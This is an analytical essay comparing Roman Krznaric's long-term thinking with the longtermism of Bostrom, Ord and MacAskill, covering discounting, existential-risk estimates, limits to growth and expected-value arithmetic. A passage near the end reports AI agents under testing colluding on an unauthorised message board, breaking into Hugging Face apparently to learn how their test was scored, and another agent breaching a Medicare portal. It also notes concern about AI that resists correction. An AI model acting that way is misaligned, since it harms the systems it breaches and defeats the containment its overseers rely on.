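# Roman Krznaric and effective-altruist longtermism

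## Krznaric, the longtermists and what they share

Roman Krznaric is an Australian-born social philosopher who writes about long-term thinking, meaning planning and caring across generations. In *The Good Ancestor* (2020), he asked how people and governments might serve those who will live centuries from now. Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who became known for their work at Oxford, have argued for longtermism, the related view that making the distant future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people face today. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.

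All four men hold that people not yet born matter morally, but they disagree about what follows from that. Krznaric has said little about longtermism by name, so a comparison has to rely on inference from what he has said about other subjects.

### Krznaric's route to the future

Krznaric grew up in Sydney and Hong Kong, took a PhD in political science at Essex and worked on human rights in Guatemala, according to the biography accompanying his talk *Becoming a Better Ancestor* (2020). He gave the talk for the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that encourages people to think on a scale of 10,000 years, and he is one of its research fellows. He is also a senior research fellow at Oxford's Centre for Eudaimonia and Human Flourishing, according to the New Statesman's *Roman Krznaric Q&A* (2024).

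For more than a decade before *The Good Ancestor*, Krznaric's subject was empathy. He wrote a book on it and founded the Empathy Museum, an arts organisation. In an interview with Henderson, in *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*, he said empathy led him to long-term thinking because he had always struggled with how to empathise with people who do not exist yet and "whose lives you can barely imagine". He also gave a political reason. In ten years of researching and teaching democratic governance, it had never occurred to him that future generations have no vote and no voice.

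His third reason was irritation at how vague the idea of long-term thinking was. While researching the book he talked to dozens of psychologists, economists, investors and officials who wanted more of it, and few could tell him what it was. His own answer, set out in the Long Now Foundation's *Six Ways to Think Long Term*, starts with a threshold of a hundred years, roughly the longest human life. He then describes six ways of thinking beyond it: deep-time humility (grasping how brief human history is), a legacy mindset (wanting strangers in the future to remember us well), intergenerational justice (weighing the interests of later generations), cathedral thinking (starting projects that outlast a lifetime), holistic forecasting (mapping several possible paths for civilisation) and a transcendent goal (for him, one-planet thriving, or living well within the limits of Earth's living systems).

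Krznaric does not think a long horizon is good in itself. In the FUTURES Podcast's *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, recorded in 2020, he said he saw nothing "necessarily inherently good about long-termism". His examples were Hitler's Thousand Year Reich, the dynasty that rules North Korea, and a Goldman Sachs boss who boasted of being "long-term greedy". He was using "long-termism" for any concern with the distant future, good or bad, so the remark is not a verdict on MacAskill and Ord.

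Other writers have distinguished the two ideas more sharply than he has. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a text on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an argument by Rupert Read and Émile Torres that longtermism conflicts with long-term thinking, which they regard as an ethical practice of care for other people and for the planet. Krznaric's readers may be sympathetic to their conclusion.

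In *History for Tomorrow* (2024), Krznaric turned from the future to the past thousand years. The Hay Festival advertised it with questions such as what people might learn from the origins of capitalism about controlling AI, and from the coffee houses of Georgian London about taming social media.

### What Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill added

Alice Crary, a hostile critic, recounts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that Ord and MacAskill founded effective altruism at Oxford around 2010 as a programme for getting the most good out of each donation, and that it concentrated at first on global poverty and factory farming. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, an interview with Mounk, MacAskill argues that people study an investment before they put money into it but almost never study a charity. He says the best health charities can save a child's life for a few thousand dollars, while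 the United States government will normally spend millions to save a life. He concludes that donors who care about helping strangers should look for the charities that do the most good for the money.

The philosopher Peter Singer had already made the moral part of this argument. He argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their suit, and that it is hard to see why a child on another continent has a weaker claim to help. Longtermists argue that if physical distance does not weaken that claim, distance in time does not either.

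Bostrom began working on the future earlier and from a different starting point. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and by 2001 he was writing about what he called existential risks, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on his career. These are risks of human extinction or of another disaster that would permanently destroy humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In 2005 he set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study such risks.

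He also showed how heavily the future can weigh in an expected-value calculation. To find the expected value of an action, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, so on this measure it beats the certainty of saving nine hundred. When the future at stake is enormous, even a tiny chance of protecting it can outweigh large, certain benefits. In a passage quoted in a critical article from global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, Bostrom put the value of cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point far above that of a billion human lives.

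Ord brought these ideas to a general readership in *The Precipice* (2020), where he estimated the probabilities of particular existential risks and argued that humanity spends far too little on reducing them. He and MacAskill had coined the word "longtermism" around 2017. MacAskill then wrote the movement's best-known statement, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which he proposed assessing a long-run effect by how much better it makes the world at any one time, how long it lasts, and whether it would have happened anyway. Hyde (2023) calls this scheme, combined with expected value, the "longtermist ethical calculus", and thinks that a consistently long-term view leads to absurdity.

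MacAskill distinguishes longtermism, which holds that the long-term future is one key moral priority among several, from strong longtermism, which holds that it is the top priority. On the strong view, the effects of our actions on the far future matter most and can outweigh nearly everything that happens this century. *What We Owe the Future* mostly defends the weaker view, although MacAskill has said he is sympathetic to the strong one. Much of the dispute over longtermism arises because critics attack the strong view while defenders argue for the weaker one.

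### Three premises

MacAskill reduces his argument to three premises, quoted in the futures magazine Farsight: people who do not exist yet matter morally, there may be a very large number of them, and what we do now can improve their lives. Krznaric has published nothing that addresses these premises one by one, and *The Good Ancestor* came out two years before MacAskill's book. But Krznaric's statements from 2020 are clear enough to compare with them.

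He accepts the first almost completely. In his Long Now Foundation essay he asks how anyone could ignore the wellbeing of future people and think that our own "is of such greater value". Read strictly, this rules out a strong preference for the present but leaves room for a mild one, whereas MacAskill counts harm as harm whenever it occurs. Krznaric comes closer to MacAskill on discounting, the economist's practice of giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it occurs. He told the FUTURES Podcast that, for ecological risks at least, discounting made no moral or logical sense to him, since no amount of extra wealth will let our descendants refreeze Greenland.

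Krznaric accepts the second premise. He cites an estimate of 6.75 trillion births over the next 50,000 years and uses it as MacAskill might, to show how far the unborn outnumber the living. However, he introduces the argument as "one approach, rooted in utilitarian philosophy", and presents Indigenous ideas of stewardship alongside it.

On the third, all of *The Good Ancestor* assumes that present choices affect the distant future. Krznaric chose a century as his threshold because it takes us into "futures that we can influence but not participate in ourselves", and he likes to cite the sewers of Victorian London, which still work. He has little faith in forecasters, but people can influence the future without predicting everything that will happen in it, as the planners of those sewers did.

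So Krznaric accepts all three premises, and he draws a conclusion that sounds like MacAskill's when he calls "How can we be good ancestors?" the most important question of our time. On a literal reading of the definition, he is a longtermist, though he has not adopted the label. But the premises alone do not commit him to ranking causes by expected value or to putting extinction ahead of other harms, and he and the effective-altruist longtermists disagree on those points.

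Krznaric and the longtermists name many of the same dangers. In Triodos Bank's *Q&A with Roman Krznaric*, he gave pandemics, AI, bioweapons, racial injustice and the ecological crisis as reasons for thinking long term. When Mounk asked MacAskill to rank four threats, he put AI first, then pandemics, then nuclear war, with climate and environmental damage last. Krznaric includes racial injustice because he sees it as something "bad ancestors" handed down, but it has no obvious place on a list of things that might end humanity.

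### Two traditions

Krznaric took his title from Jonas Salk, the immunologist who developed the first polio vaccine. Salk asked in a 1977 speech, "Are we being good ancestors?", and Krznaric told Darmody, in *A Conversation with Roman Krznaric*, that he came across the phrase through the Long Now Foundation. The foundation also introduced him to Stewart Brand's book about its 10,000-year clock and to the musician Brian Eno's idea of a "long now". He drew on environmentalism too, taking up the ecological economics of Herman Daly and the systems thinking of Donella Meadows. Meadows held that changing the beliefs and goals behind a system achieves much more than adjusting taxes and subsidies. Krznaric's training in politics also leads him to look for movements, institutions and shared stories that could change how a whole society treats time.

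The longtermists come from philanthropy and from analytic moral philosophy, above all from Singer and Derek Parfit. They typically ask where one more dollar or one more career would do the most good, given what other people are already doing. To answer that, they naturally want probabilities and rankings. Krznaric has less use for either because he wants a change in culture.

In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* (August 2022), Dave Karpf, a critic of both camps, called the Long Now Foundation "very West Coast and very late 1990s tech", and longtermism "very Oxford/Cambridge" and steeped in moral philosophy. He wrote that both are techno-optimist: they believe that technological change is speeding up, that it is good on balance, and that we live at a turning point in history. He also criticized both for neglecting people alive today. As an example, he cited Danny Hillis, the inventor of the Long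 Now clock, who had co-founded a company for cancer research but told an interviewer that the clock mattered more.

Karpf's description of the foundation was not about Krznaric, one of its fellows, and it fits him badly. Krznaric does believe in the turning point; he calls the struggle against short-termism the defining one of our generation. But he does not share the optimism about technology. He told the FUTURES Podcast that he had tried to stay neutral on technology but had become sceptical about some kinds of it, and that he would prefer an economic revolution to a technological one. Four years later, in RNZ's *How you can use the past to navigate the present* (2024), he made a similar complaint, that we look to technology too often for answers. He does support the clock. When Henderson raised the charge that it was a vanity project for its funder, Jeff Bezos, Krznaric admitted the tension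 but defended the clock as a symbol, like a medieval cathedral. He also lives in Oxford, so the geography in Karpf's description does not fit him either.

The intellectual traditions behind Krznaric and the longtermists also overlap. Karpf proposes discounting the moral claims of future people more heavily the further off they live, and Krznaric's remarks on that point put him closer to the longtermists than to Karpf. Prospect's 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future* described morality for MacAskill as a matter of empathy, of putting ourselves in everyone's shoes, a description that would also fit Krznaric's books. Ord suggests that our duties to later generations may rest on what earlier ones did for us. Krznaric makes almost the same argument when he asks people to treat future generations as they would have wanted past generations to treat them.

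### Longtermism in 2026

The Oxford institutes that developed longtermism have closed. Bostrom's institute closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff, as reported in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. MacAskill co-founded the Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018 with philanthropic money and closed at the end of July 2025.

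MacAskill has left his Oxford post. His staff profile, Forethought's *William MacAskill*, lists him as a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research group he co-founded that started work in mid-2024. Forethought studies the arrival of AI more capable than people, and its researchers liken their approach to that of Bostrom's old institute. MacAskill's papers from 2026 cover the character that AI systems should have, an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at essentially all mental work), and "viatopia". Viatopia is his word for a society that has not settled on a final ideal but is well placed to find a good one, whereas Krznaric has already named his goal.

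The movement has also grown close to the AI industry and become rich from it. Many founders and employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have close ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Dina (2026) had already described the prospect of such donations in August, in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, while noting that the movement was still recovering from the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to the movement. It is unclear how much of the money will go to longtermist work, since effective altruists also fund global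 health.

Critics see a conflict of interest. On the day of the flotation, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists had become too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and called for "humanists" to take the lead instead.

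## Ecological limits and technological futures in The Good Ancestor

The last of Krznaric's six ways of thinking long term is to have a goal for humanity, which he calls a telos, the ancient Greek word for an ultimate purpose. He needs one because long-term thinking can serve bad ends as easily as good ones. His goal is one-planet thriving. Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill hope that technology will eventually take people much further than that, and this is their plainest disagreement with Krznaric.

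Krznaric took the idea that people need a purpose larger than themselves from the Austrian psychiatrist Viktor Frankl. He told the FUTURES Podcast that a species needs one too, however many different futures its members want. The astronomer Carl Sagan had called for "a long-term goal and a sacred project", a phrase that the investment firm Baillie Gifford (2021) used when introducing Krznaric's idea. Sagan hoped that people would spread to other planets, whereas Krznaric wants them to learn to live "within the life-supporting systems of the natural world" on Earth, generation after generation.

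Krznaric proposes a single goal for everyone, one-planet thriving, but it is fairly loose. He said that very different visions of the future could nearly all fit inside it, which makes it more of a limit on how people live than a description of the ideal life. It therefore seems less like the kind of goal MacAskill hopes to avoid with his viatopia, where people fix on today's best guess and may lock in its mistakes.

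### Leaving the planet, leaving the body

In *The Good Ancestor* Krznaric considers two rival goals. Perpetual progress is the hope that material growth can continue as it has for two centuries. What he calls techno-liberation is the hope that technology will free people from the limits of the Earth or the human body. According to the architecture magazine RIBAJ, he dismantles the arguments for planetary escape and transhumanism "with clinical efficiency". He was less absolute in conversation.

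On the podcast, Krznaric divided the technological hopes into "techno-escape", "techno-split" and "techno-fix". Techno-escape is the plan to settle other planets so that humanity survives if the Earth fails. Following the astronomer Martin Rees, Krznaric thinks people should solve this planet's problems first, as a mountaineer puts the base camp in order before the climb. He does not object in principle to living on Mars, and said that once those problems are solved "we can do as much terraforming of Mars as we like".

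Krznaric uses "techno-split" to mean transhumanism, the project of using technology to extend human life and abilities. He worries, crediting the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that the rich will enhance themselves first and then treat everyone else as colonists treated their subjects, or as people treat animals now. Yet he regards many of these enhancements as more or less inevitable. Part of him believes that for the next couple of hundred years enhanced people would still fall in love and get anxious, and that the rest of us would recognise them as our own kind.

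Krznaric objects most firmly to techno-fix, the belief that people can carry on as they are because engineers will repair the damage. His example is geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. There is no second planet to test it on, and an attempt that stopped the Asian monsoon could kill billions. He invokes the precautionary principle of environmental law and says that people alive now have no right to impose such a risk on future generations.

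In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom starts from what people would lose by staying as they are. He argues that humans can reach only a small part of the possible range of thoughts, feelings and relationships, much as a chimpanzee cannot grasp what a human conversation is like. Better minds and longer lives might open up the rest. He answers the fear of a split by making wide access to the technology one of the conditions for the project. Whether the first owners would agree to share it is a political question, and on that question Krznaric's argument is stronger.

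Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sharpens the conflict by counting "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe. In this scenario, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, when it would have nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is feasible. A society that thrived on one planet for ever and chose never to develop further would probably fall into that category, though Krznaric regards such a society as a success.

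Krznaric, however, asks only for a delay in settling space, not a permanent halt. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that because the universe will remain usable for billions of years, a delay wastes a small fraction of it, while extinction wastes everything. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Five centuries spent repairing Earth's ecology would then be justified if they cut the risk by a twenty-thousandth of a percentage point. Bostrom did not apply this calculation to Krznaric's proposal, but it supports Krznaric's order of priorities, provided that the wait makes humanity safer.

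### Why growth has to stop

Krznaric's case against perpetual progress begins with the S-curve, in which something grows slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears a limit. The simplest mathematical version is the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the size of a population, r its natural growth rate and K the largest population that its surroundings can support. While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, when N reaches half of K, and then falls toward zero as N approaches K.

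Krznaric applies the S-curve to civilisations, which he says typically pass an inflection point, mature and then decline. He adds the decline himself, because a logistic curve levels off and stays level. A decline would require a society to overshoot its limit and damage what supports it, reducing the carrying capacity, K.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues, supplied such a mechanism. They wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group that now includes Krznaric. Their computer model linked population, industrial output, food, pollution and natural resources. In the standard run, growth uses up the richest resources, so industry spends more and more of its capital extracting what is left. Eventually it cannot replace its worn-out machinery. Output falls, farming loses the supplies it gets from industry, and population falls too,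 all before 2100. When the modellers doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. In other runs, people limited growth early and settled into a stable state, which is roughly what Krznaric hopes for.

Economists objected at the time that the model left out prices. When a material runs short, its price rises, and people use less of it or find a substitute. This objection weakens the model's forecasts about particular resources, but it applies less to damage that nobody pays for, such as the harm from carbon emissions, and Krznaric worries most about this kind of damage.

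His third argument, from Herman Daly, does not depend on a forecast. The economy takes all its materials from the biosphere and returns all its waste there. Because the biosphere is finite and not growing, the flow of materials through the economy, which Daly called throughput, cannot grow for ever. That conclusion follows, but it applies to tonnes of material, and governments pursue growth measured in money. A country can in principle get richer by making better software or medicines while using less material. To show that income growth must also stop soon, Krznaric needs the further claim that economies cannot cut their use of materials fast enough while they grow. He told the FUTURES Podcast that people already use about 1.6 Earths' worth of resources a year, "depending on how you measure it". That is evidence that present use is too high, but it does not show whether richer economies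 could reduce it.

MacAskill agrees that growth must end eventually. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would become about 10^86 times larger, and there are fewer atoms than that in the observable universe. In *On Being a Good Ancestor*, a review of both men's books for the Christian magazine Plough, Christman (2022) was surprised that MacAskill foresees an eventual steady-state economy. MacAskill fears that progress will stop too early, when people can destroy themselves but cannot yet protect themselves. He compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if they stay still and so has to keep going to the top.

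Krznaric compares humanity to a climber at base camp, while MacAskill compares it to one halfway up a rock face, and the choice between their policies depends largely on which comparison is right. Halting growth makes people safer if the main dangers come from growth itself, but leaves them exposed for longer if the dangers come from weapons and pathogens that already exist. Read and Torres, who set longtermism against long-term thinking, accuse MacAskill of being seduced by endless growth. Krznaric does not make this accusation, though his argument points the same way.

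### Two definitions of existential risk

Krznaric takes the longtermists' dangers seriously. In *The Good Ancestor* he names AI, genetically engineered pandemics and nuclear war as existential risks, which he defines as "low-probability but high-impact events which could be caused by new technologies". Toby Ord uses the term in Nick Bostrom's sense to mean the permanent loss of humanity's potential, a definition that also covers a tyranny that never ends.

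Ord defines existential risk by its result, while Krznaric defines it by its cause and likelihood. Krznaric's wording excludes asteroids, because no technology causes them. It also excludes any danger that becomes likely, which is awkward for anyone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Because "high-impact" has no threshold, a laboratory leak that killed fifty million people would qualify, whereas Ord would call it a terrible disaster that humanity could recover from.

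The oddest consequence is that Krznaric's own definition excludes ecological collapse, the main subject of his book, because it is not a sudden event and he does not consider it improbable. Ord's definition would include it if the collapse were permanent. This exclusion does little harm to Krznaric's argument, because he never uses the category to decide what matters most. Ord does use it that way, so he has to be careful about what he includes.

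### How dangerous is climate change?

Ord published these estimates in 2020. Each is the chance that a given danger causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
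| All risks, including others not listed here | 1 in 6 |

These are personal judgements, and Ord warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his estimate were three times too high for AI and three times too low for climate change, the corrected figure for AI would still be about eleven times the one for climate change. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he described how the risks had changed but did not issue a new table. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the worst emissions paths had become less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen.

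MacAskill reached a similar view of climate change in *What We Owe the Future*. Because solar power had become cheap and governments had promised to cut emissions, he thought extreme warming was less likely than it had once seemed, and that civilisation would probably survive it. He wrote that even with fifteen degrees of warming, most regions would not become too hot for crops. This claim is the weakest part of MacAskill's case, and several climate researchers rejected it when Torres asked them about it. Drought, floods or pests can destroy a crop long before heat alone would, and countries short of food may go to war.

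Longtermists reply that they still care about climate change despite its low place on this list. Ord counts it as a risk factor too, because it makes other catastrophes more likely by putting countries under strain. MacAskill treats cutting carbon emissions as the benchmark for other longtermist projects, because it saves lives from air pollution now and protects people later. He also gives a less familiar reason, which is that if a nuclear war destroyed industry after people had burned all the easily reached coal, the survivors would have little to start a second industrial revolution with. Christman called this "lurching to the right conclusion after a ten-mile detour".

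MacAskill and Krznaric both want coal left in the ground, but they differ over how much money and talent should go toward keeping it there, largely because they count different losses. Warming that killed hundreds of millions of people and wiped out half of all species could leave Ord's one-in-a-thousand estimate of existential risk from climate change unchanged, provided that humanity recovered. Krznaric counts that loss in full. Longtermists can count it too, but if they rank dangers by the chance that humanity never recovers, most of the loss has no effect on the ranking.

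Krznaric and MacAskill disagree more deeply about the value of nature. Krznaric favours rewilding, or returning land to natural processes, and thinks people should feel that the living world is sacred. MacAskill judges nature by the wellbeing of the animals in it. He finds it plausible, though uncertain, that most wild animals have lives worse than not existing, in which case human expansion may have been good for them by reducing their numbers. Few of Krznaric's readers would accept that, but Ord offers them a better argument. In about a billion years the brightening sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, and only a species with advanced technology could save the biosphere. Even someone who valued nature above humanity would therefore have a reason to want humanity to survive and keep developing technology.

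### AI as a runaway system

Four years after *The Good Ancestor*, Krznaric compared AI with financial capitalism in *History for Tomorrow*. A blog review, *‘History for Tomorrow’ by Roman Krznaric* (2025), summarises the argument. His cases are the Dutch East India Company and John Law, the Scottish financier whose schemes in eighteenth-century France ended in a crash. He sees both finance and AI as human creations without feelings that grow into vast systems nobody fully controls. Trouble in one part then spreads to the others, as a bank failure does. The dangers he lists are fake information, mass unemployment and military use.

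Krznaric looks for a remedy in the co-operatives and mutual aid societies, which their members owned jointly. He would like ownership of AI to be spread in the same way, and admits that this would be hard. Harrison and Grünewald (2025) promised lessons for "the battle to control artificial intelligence" in the programme description for *How to fix the future*, a podcast episode with Krznaric as the guest.

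Ord worries mainly about an AI system that is more capable than people, pursues goals they did not intend and resists correction. Giving everyone a share in the company would not fix that, since a co-operative can lose control of a machine as easily as a corporation can. But an AI that did exactly as its owners asked could still put millions of people out of work, a harm that Ord's estimate does not include.

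Critics often call the AI extinction scenario speculative. Krznaric is not among them, since he put AI on his own list of existential risks. The philosopher Véliz (2026) makes a version of this criticism in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*. When somebody announces a better than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, she advises asking who benefits from the prediction and what data it comes from. The first question is fair to ask an executive whose company is about to sell shares, but it has little relevance to Ord, a philosopher writing in 2020. The second does apply to him, because he had no record of past AI catastrophes to draw on.

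There is now some evidence about the earlier steps of the argument. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026), OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The prime minister called the incident unacceptable and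 its direct effects minor.

The two cases did real but limited harm. Neither shows that AI could kill everyone. To do that, a system would also have to gain enough power and keep people from shutting it down. Jerry Kaplan discussed that summer's incidents with Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and still thought the "doomers" were wrong. But one premise of the extinction argument, that capable agents will break rules in pursuit of goals nobody meant to give them, is no longer speculative. The Hugging Face attack also fits Krznaric's picture quite well, because the behaviour spread through many agents and then beyond the company running them.

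### Who is to blame, and could it work?

Christman calls *The Good Ancestor* "mostly unobjectionable", but does not mean this as praise. Krznaric writes that "we" are ruining the Earth. Christman thinks he should have written "they", meaning the owners of capital, who have built an economy in which everyone else has to help wreck the planet to eat. He finds the omission puzzling because Krznaric readily praises Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest movement.

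Christman's objection is fair to Krznaric's choice of pronoun but less fair to his proposals. Krznaric blames an economic system for short-term thinking, and several of his remedies would cost the owners of capital a good deal. He would tax shares according to how long investors hold them, and he wants to stop a small elite from owning the supply of renewable energy. In *History for Tomorrow* he goes further and names fossil-fuel companies as culprits, comparing them with the lobby that defended slavery in Britain. Ord and MacAskill are more open to the objection because they often write about humanity as though it were one person, such as a reckless teenager, which doesn't distinguish the owners of capital from everyone else.

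The Guardian's review, in July 2020, doubted whether the book's remedies were workable, and the size of the task gives that doubt some support. If people use 1.6 Earths' worth of resources a year, they have to cut their total use by three-eighths to get back to one, while billions of them are still poor and need to consume more. Krznaric points to Amsterdam, which in 2020 adopted a model of economic life within planetary limits developed by his wife, the economist Kate Raworth. The city aimed to reuse all its materials by 2050. It has yet to meet that target, however, and a rich city can import much of what it uses from places with no such target.

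Krznaric's best example of a whole society that lived this way is Japan between 1603 and 1868, where people reused, repaired or recycled almost everything. The blog review *‘History for Tomorrow’ by Roman Krznaric* remarked that it was not encouraging that so many of his models came from societies that no longer exist. This one had a good record, lasting more than 250 years, but under a hereditary military government. Krznaric wants a similar result by democratic means, including citizens' assemblies, but no democracy has yet achieved it.

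## The 2021 Vox article on prediction and the number of future lives

Samuel (2021) interviewed both Krznaric and Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who had developed the case for strong longtermism with MacAskill, for *What we owe to future generations*, an article on the American news site Vox. The article also covers lawsuits and experiments that try to give future people a voice. Krznaric and Greaves differ in it mainly over how much anyone can know about the distant future, though Samuel does not report either of them responding to the other. Some of Krznaric's views appear only in Samuel's paraphrase, including his view on predicting technology, which separates him most clearly from Greaves.

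### Why a later life counts as much

Krznaric told Samuel that if it is wrong to plant a bomb on a train and kill children now, it is also wrong if the bomb goes off in ten years. Greaves imagined a child suffering terribly 300 years from now, and said it would be "pretty strange" to think that suffering less important just because it is in the future.

Both examples illustrate the claim that time alone does not reduce moral weight, but the bomb example concerns a duty not to harm people, while the child example concerns a duty to help them. Somebody could refuse to plant the bomb and still doubt that they owe money to strangers three centuries away. Greaves also stipulated that the suffering was completely predictable and that people now could do as much about it as about a child's suffering today, but real choices about the year 2321 rarely meet those conditions.

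They both reject a form of discounting. A government that discounts at a yearly rate r divides a benefit t years away by (1 + r)^t. At 3% a year, a benefit 100 years away counts for about one nineteenth of the same benefit today. Applied to welfare itself, that rate would make the suffering of Greaves's child count for about one seven-thousandth of the same suffering today.

Economists have better reasons to discount money. Money invested now will grow, and later generations may be richer and so gain less from each extra pound. Greaves can accept these reasons. She objects only to pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, says that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Krznaric goes further when he remarks that no amount of wealth will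 refreeze Greenland, because he also challenges discounting on the grounds that later generations will be richer, at least for damage that money cannot repair.

If population and welfare stayed constant forever, a 3% annual rate of pure time preference would leave everything after the first century with about 5% of the total value. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, admit that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. They say that almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference, but cite a survey in which only 38% of economists who specialise in discounting agreed that the rate should be about zero.

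### A hundred million lives from a tiny chance

Counting later lives equally does not settle how much to do for them. For that, longtermists also count how many there could be. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. He then imagined cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8:

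10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

The expected value of the effort is a hundred million lives, although it will almost certainly make no difference. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, so saving a hundred million people that way would cost $400 billion. On Bostrom's figures, a donor who could buy the tiny cut in risk for less than that would do more good by buying it than by funding nets.

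Bostrom openly assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that two are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Many people who care about future generations would reject the assumption that prior existence makes no difference. Preventing extinction mostly allows people to come into existence, which is not the same as saving them from death. Krznaric's bomb example does not support the assumption, since the children on the train exist when the bomb goes off.

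The result also depends heavily on how many people are assumed to live in the future. With Krznaric's figure of 6.75 trillion births instead of 10^16, the same cut in risk would be worth 67,500 lives, less than a thousandth of Bostrom's total. Krznaric is not known to have done this calculation.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts Bostrom's multiplication but calls it misleading. Humanity faces a risk of extinction in every century, and for all 10^16 lives to happen it would have to survive ten million centuries in a row. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of that is (1 − r)^10,000,000. Raising this chance from nothing to even 10^-8 requires r to fall to about two in a million. Ord put the risk for the present century at one in six, so the change that Bostrom describes as minute could require the risk per century to fall by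 a factor of nearly 100,000 and stay that low.

A project that lowers the risk only in this century may achieve far less. If the risk were one in six in every century, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries after this one. In Bostrom's scenario, cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 would then be worth about fifty lives instead of a hundred million.

Ord thinks the danger is temporary, and that the risk could stay low permanently once people learn to manage their new technologies. If the risk fell almost to zero, the estimate would return to a hundred million. But this is a forecast about technology and politics over millions of years, and Krznaric has little faith in such forecasts.

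### Air, water and place

According to Samuel, Krznaric is not confident that people can predict the knock-on effects of technological change, and finds it easier to be sure that some ecological changes would be good. Samuel's own example is giving money to groups that limit climate change and prevent pandemics. Krznaric said that any creatures like us in 200 or 300 years will "need air to breathe and water to drink". His advice for thinking long term was "don't think about time, think about place".

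Krznaric took the idea from Janine Benyus, a biologist who studies what designers can learn from nature. In *Roman Krznaric talks to Huw Morris about his latest book*, he said that other species have thrived for 10,000 generations or more by taking care of the place that will take care of their offspring.

Krznaric is right that people's basic needs are easier to predict than their machines. It's harder to know which of today's policies will still be supplying clean water in 300 years. But some ecological effects do last. Part of the carbon dioxide people emit today will still be in the air in thousands of years, whoever is in government. Krznaric's confidence also depends on future beings being "creatures like us", whereas Greaves and MacAskill take seriously the possibility of conscious computer programs, which would not need air to breathe.

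Survival for 10,000 generations is weaker evidence. Humans have also lasted about that long, at thirty years to a generation, and many species that never damaged their own habitats died out after an asteroid struck 66 million years ago.

Krznaric deals with uncertainty through holistic forecasting, which starts by accepting that nobody knows which future will happen. The forecaster looks for patterns that recur over long periods, such as the S-curve, and uses them to sketch several paths that civilisation might take, so that people can prepare for more than one. In *The Good Ancestor*, the paths are breakdown, reform of the present system and transformation into a different one.

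Unlike an expected-value calculation, this method can work without a probability for each path. Protecting a city's water supply makes sense whether its economy collapses or flourishes, so the city doesn't have to decide which is more likely. The method is less helpful when money is short, because considering several scenarios might show that the water supply and AI research are both worth paying for without showing how to divide a budget between them. Greaves and MacAskill can give an answer, but only by supplying numbers that nobody can check.

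Some effective altruists distrust those numbers too. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends measures with solid support and some way of telling whether they are working, much as most investors do better by holding a broad range of shares than by trying to beat the market. By its calculation, if there are 10^24 lives to come, it would be cost-effective to spend the entire yearly output of the United States on cutting existential risk by half a trillionth of one percentage point. The essay accepts much of the longtermists' moral outlook but treats this result as a reason to doubt their method.

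### How far ahead to look

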